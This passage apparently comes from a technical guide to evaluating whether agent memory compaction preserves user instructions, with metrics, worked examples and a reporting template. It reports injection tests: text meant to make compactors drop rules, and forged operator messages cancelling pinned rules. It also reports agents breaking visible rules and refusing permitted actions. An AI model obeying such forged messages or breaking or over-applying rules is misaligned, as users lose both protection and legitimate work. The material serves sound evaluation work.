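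An average can't replace the flag either. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, out of ProgramBench's three, and Salle and colleagues report that it never omitted all three. The share of summaries with a loss could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter, if each of those omitted two rules, to about half, if each omitted one.

A compactor can also warn that it can't keep everything it should. Zerhoudi and colleagues' TypeCompact copies rules and procedures word for word and returns "unsafe" if they don't fit in the space available. In the few configurations where rules and procedures took up the most space, it returned "unsafe" 28 percent of the time and otherwise kept every rule its classifier had labelled. Without the final check, it appeared to have perfect recall on the same configurations but silently dropped an average of 57 percent of the constraints it should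 have kept.

An evaluator should report these refusals separately, because leaving them out would make the method look as if it always worked, and counting them as ordinary losses would penalize it for warning the user.

### Repeated compaction and small samples

All the scores so far describe one compaction. A retention rate of 95 percent sounds high, but if losses are independent, the share left after ten rounds is:

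0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each of the four prohibitions in a history has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, and losses are independent, the chance that all four survive is 0.60⁴, or 13 percent. Measured losses have not been independent, so evaluators should run the later rounds rather than calculate their results.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of methods for shortening a model's memory, predicts that errors grow faster than linearly when an agent repeatedly summarizes its own summaries. This would require later rounds of summarizing to do more damage than earlier ones. If losses are independent, later rounds do less damage because fewer statements remain to lose. When each round keeps 95 percent of the remaining statements, the first round loses 5 percent of the original statements and the tenth loses about 3 percent.

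The paper's own small experiment doesn't settle the question. Qwen2.5-1.5B read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory from time to time. When each summary replaced the previous memory, the model recalled 33 to 56 percent of the facts, with the lowest recall after the most compactions. When the system kept the original text and looked up the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95 percent.

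The difference is large, but it may not carry over to instructions. A system can use a question about a fact to work out what to look up, but nothing prompts an agent to look for a ban it has forgotten.

Even a compactor with no observed losses may lose some instructions. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of seeing no losses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

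p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 trials the limit is about 3 percent. A compactor that lost 3 percent of instructions per round would lose about a quarter of them over ten rounds, again assuming independence. Showing that the loss rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials with no losses.

Chen gives such a limit for constraint pinning, a method that keeps rules outside the summary. There were no violations in 270 runs, which gives an interval of 0 to 1.4 percent. The upper end is slightly higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval uses a stricter cutoff. Each model in the main experiment had only 27 runs, so the limit for a single model is about 10 percent. All the runs also used the same nine tasks, so the sample for estimating the share of other kinds of rule the method would fail on is nine, and the limit is 28 percent.

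Statements from one history are not independent, because a summary can lose several of them at once. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole histories when they calculate a confidence interval, as Fox and colleagues did with whole consultations.

An interval for sampling error doesn't account for a model judge's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human-labelled cases the correction used, and which sources of randomness the interval includes. It also recommends checking whether the judge is equally accurate for each system being compared.

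Suppose two compactors both keep 60 percent of instructions, and the judge correctly marks all of these as kept. The judge also wrongly marks 2 percent of lost instructions as kept for the first compactor and 10 percent for the second, which writes vaguer summaries. The measured retention rates would be 60.8 and 64 percent, so the vaguer compactor would appear better. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend would remove this error only if the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates separately for each compactor.

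### Plotting retention against summary length

A longer summary has room for more instructions, so a retention rate means little without the summary's length. Colaco and Lahjouji propose COMPACT-Bench, a benchmark in which researchers report accuracy over a range of memory budgets. They measure each budget in bytes per token of original history to compare very different methods. For written summaries, it is enough to report the summary's length as a share of the history's.

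Results from Zerhoudi and colleagues show why a range matters. The table gives the share of safety rules that each method kept in 20 configurations for coding agents:

| Method | 50% of original length | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeCompact | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| MaRS-FL | 99% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 39% | 24% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 21% | 8% | 1% |

MaRS-FL is the researchers' own version of a rival method that ranks every item on a single scale of usefulness. It looked as good as TypeCompact at the 50 percent budget but kept about half as many rules as TypeCompact at 10 percent, so an evaluator who tested only the larger budget would miss the difference.

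TypeCompact also lost other kinds of statements by keeping so many rules. In a larger test at 50 percent, it preserved only about half of the beliefs and preferences, while keeping the first half of the text preserved 75 percent of the beliefs and 63 percent of the preferences. An evaluator should therefore plot a separate curve for each kind of statement.

The plot should also mark the minimum safe budget, which Zerhoudi and colleagues define as the combined length of all the constraints and procedures. Below that length, no compactor can copy them all word for word. The four statements in the inbox session take up about 40 tokens, so any ordinary summary has room for them, and lack of space can't explain why a 2,000-token summary would omit the deletion ban.

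A random baseline would make the curve easier to interpret. In an experiment on finding a single fact in a long text, Colaco and Lahjouji included a method that discarded parts of the model's memory at random. This method did fairly well when the budget was large, because keeping most of the memory usually keeps the fact. For summaries, the equivalent baseline is a random selection of sentences from the history, cut to the same length as the summary. A compactor's advantage over this baseline shows how much its choices of what to keep contribute.

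### Scoring rules that shouldn't be there

A summary can also contain rules that the user revoked or never gave, or rules that are stricter than the original. Retention doesn't fall when a summary adds such rules, so it needs a counterpart:

precision = rules stated correctly and still in force / all rules stated in the summary

Suppose the summary of the 20-statement history also includes one revoked ban and one invented rule, and makes one of its 17 retained statements too strict. It then states 19 rules, 16 of them correct, so its precision is 84 percent.

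Counting revoked, invented and overly strict rules separately is better than combining precision and recall in an F1 score, as evaluators often do, because F1 would hide whether a summary makes the agent too cautious or too bold. Outdated permissions are best listed on their own, since they can do more damage than outdated bans.

Two studies tried to remove outdated rules from agents' memories. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each stored fact when the agent reads it. The guard withholds a fact if the memory system has visibly marked it as revoked or if its value differs from its replacement's. *TEPA (2026)* describes a method that removes an old entry when a newer one with the same key contradicts it, but archives the old entry for audits. The method removes outdated entries because they can be as relevant to a question as current ones, so a search by relevance won't filter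 them out.

Both methods depend on recognizing that a new statement replaces an old one, which is easier in a database than in a conversation. If a user writes "go ahead and delete them", nothing marks the earlier ban on deletion as revoked, and the two sentences don't give different values for the same field. An evaluator should therefore include some revocations phrased this way.

Behavioural tests also need to check that agents still carry out permitted actions, since an agent that refused every request would never break a rule. Chen tested this with seven permitted actions that resembled prohibited ones, such as emailing someone inside the company or making a purchase under the spending limit. With the rules pinned, agents completed 99 percent of these actions in 84 runs. With the rules left in the full history, they completed 90 percent and refused the rest. Chen suggests that agents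 can more easily tell what a rule allows when it is explicit and pinned.

### Systems that keep rules outside the summary

The obvious way to prevent these losses is to store instructions separately, where the compactor can't drop them. Three systems from 2026 do this with very good results, so they are a useful test of whether the scores reflect the remaining problems.

Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives. It adds any lasting instruction to a list called a registry, and the harness puts the registry after the summary at every compaction. They tested it on the planted instructions in CONPACT:

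| Histories | Instructions in the registry | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the registry | Compliance with the instruction restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

This large improvement removed nearly all of the gap between the summary alone and the restated instruction. But the registry did worse than its average in the most important category, instructions about actions, such as drafting messages without sending them. It missed 12 percent of these, compared with only 3 percent of preferences.

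The test instructions also suited the extractor because they began with "For the rest of this session". The extractor's prompt limits it to recording instructions that would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and excludes uncertain cases and anything that concerns only the current task. The extractor could therefore discard "do not delete anything until I confirm" because it concerns only the task of tidying the inbox.

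Constraint pinning works similarly. The harness copies rules into a protected buffer, inserts them word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are still there. The pinned rule uses about 47 tokens. With pinning, none of the seven models in Chen's main experiment broke a rule, even when a document included text meant to make the compactor omit the rule.

Chen then tried to defeat the method, running each test 60 times. Adding 15 irrelevant rules caused no violations. A fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules, placed in the recent conversation, caused violations in 17 percent of runs. When Chen labelled the rules as impossible to override from the conversation, the rate was 10 percent, a difference of about four runs that could be due to chance.

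That label could also create the opposite problem, because an agent that follows it will keep refusing even after the user really does lift a ban. An evaluator should test forged and genuine cancellations together, because a system could pass the forged test alone by ignoring every cancellation, or the genuine test alone by obeying every one.

TypeCompact kept 96 percent of safety rules over five rounds, counting only the rules its own classifier had labelled. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked a similar classifier against a person's labels, and it had found 88 percent of the rules. If TypeCompact's classifier also found 88 percent, and every rule it missed was lost, retention would be 0.96 × 0.88, or about 84 percent of the rules a person would list. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, since some of the missed rules would survive as ordinary facts.

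Now suppose that one of these systems keeps all 20 statements in the invented history. Plain, prohibition and weighted retention are all 100 percent, and there is no critical loss. The system could still fail in several ways:

| What goes wrong | Example from the inbox session | Scores that could stay perfect | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded an implicit rule | The school announces closures only in its newsletter | Retention of explicit instructions | An inventory that includes facts with consequences for action |
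| A rule stays after the user changes it | The user approves the deletions, but the ban remains | Retention and violation rate | Requests for actions the user has since permitted |
| The classifier doesn't recognize a rule | "Dana likes to know what the landlord hears from us" | Recall measured on the classifier's own labels | An inventory by someone who doesn't use that classifier |
| The system ignores the agent's promises | The list of unpaid invoices | Retention of user instructions | Promises in the inventory, followed up after their deadlines |

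The registry is especially vulnerable to the second and fourth problems. Its extractor adds new instructions but never removes old ones, and it reads only the user's messages. According to Chen, pinning requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover implicit rules. TypeCompact handles some of them when it uses the SafetyMargin test, but it depends just as much on what its classifier recognizes.

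Agents sometimes break rules they can see, as they did in the laboratory inbox. A system that retains every rule in its summaries therefore still needs a behavioural test, preferably one that spans more than one decision.

### A reporting template

A useful report gives readers enough information to calculate their own score. In the invented evaluation below, one compactor is tested on 50 histories. It retains 86 percent overall but only 70 percent of prohibitions.

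| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 600 feature requirements, 200 preferences and 200 prohibitions; no agent promises. A person and a model listed them separately before seeing any summary. |
| Kept statements | 570 feature requirements, 150 preferences, 140 prohibitions |
| Other labels for prohibitions | 24 weakened, 4 misbound, 32 lost |
| Critical losses | 31 of 50 histories had at least one prohibition that was not intact; 60 prohibitions in total |
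| Weights | None in the main results. The compactor beats its rival only if a prohibition counts less than two feature requirements. |
| Rules that shouldn't be there | 14 revoked (3 of them permissions), 5 invented, 9 too strict |
| Judge error | The judge recognized 97% of kept statements and 94% of the others, in a sample of 200 that a person also labelled. Correction changes prohibition retention from 70.0% to 70.3%. |
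| Confidence interval | 62% to 78% for prohibition retention, from resampling whole histories; excludes judge error |
| Rounds | Prohibition retention of 70% after one compaction, 52% after three and 44% after five |
| Budget | Prohibition retention of 58%, 70% and 83% with summaries at 0.5%, 1% and 5% of the history's length |
| Behavioural check: prohibited actions | Violations in 0 of 100 runs with the full history, 18 after compaction and 45 with no rule at any point |
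| Behavioural check: permitted actions | Agent completed 94 of 100, including 17 of 20 that the user had first banned and later allowed |
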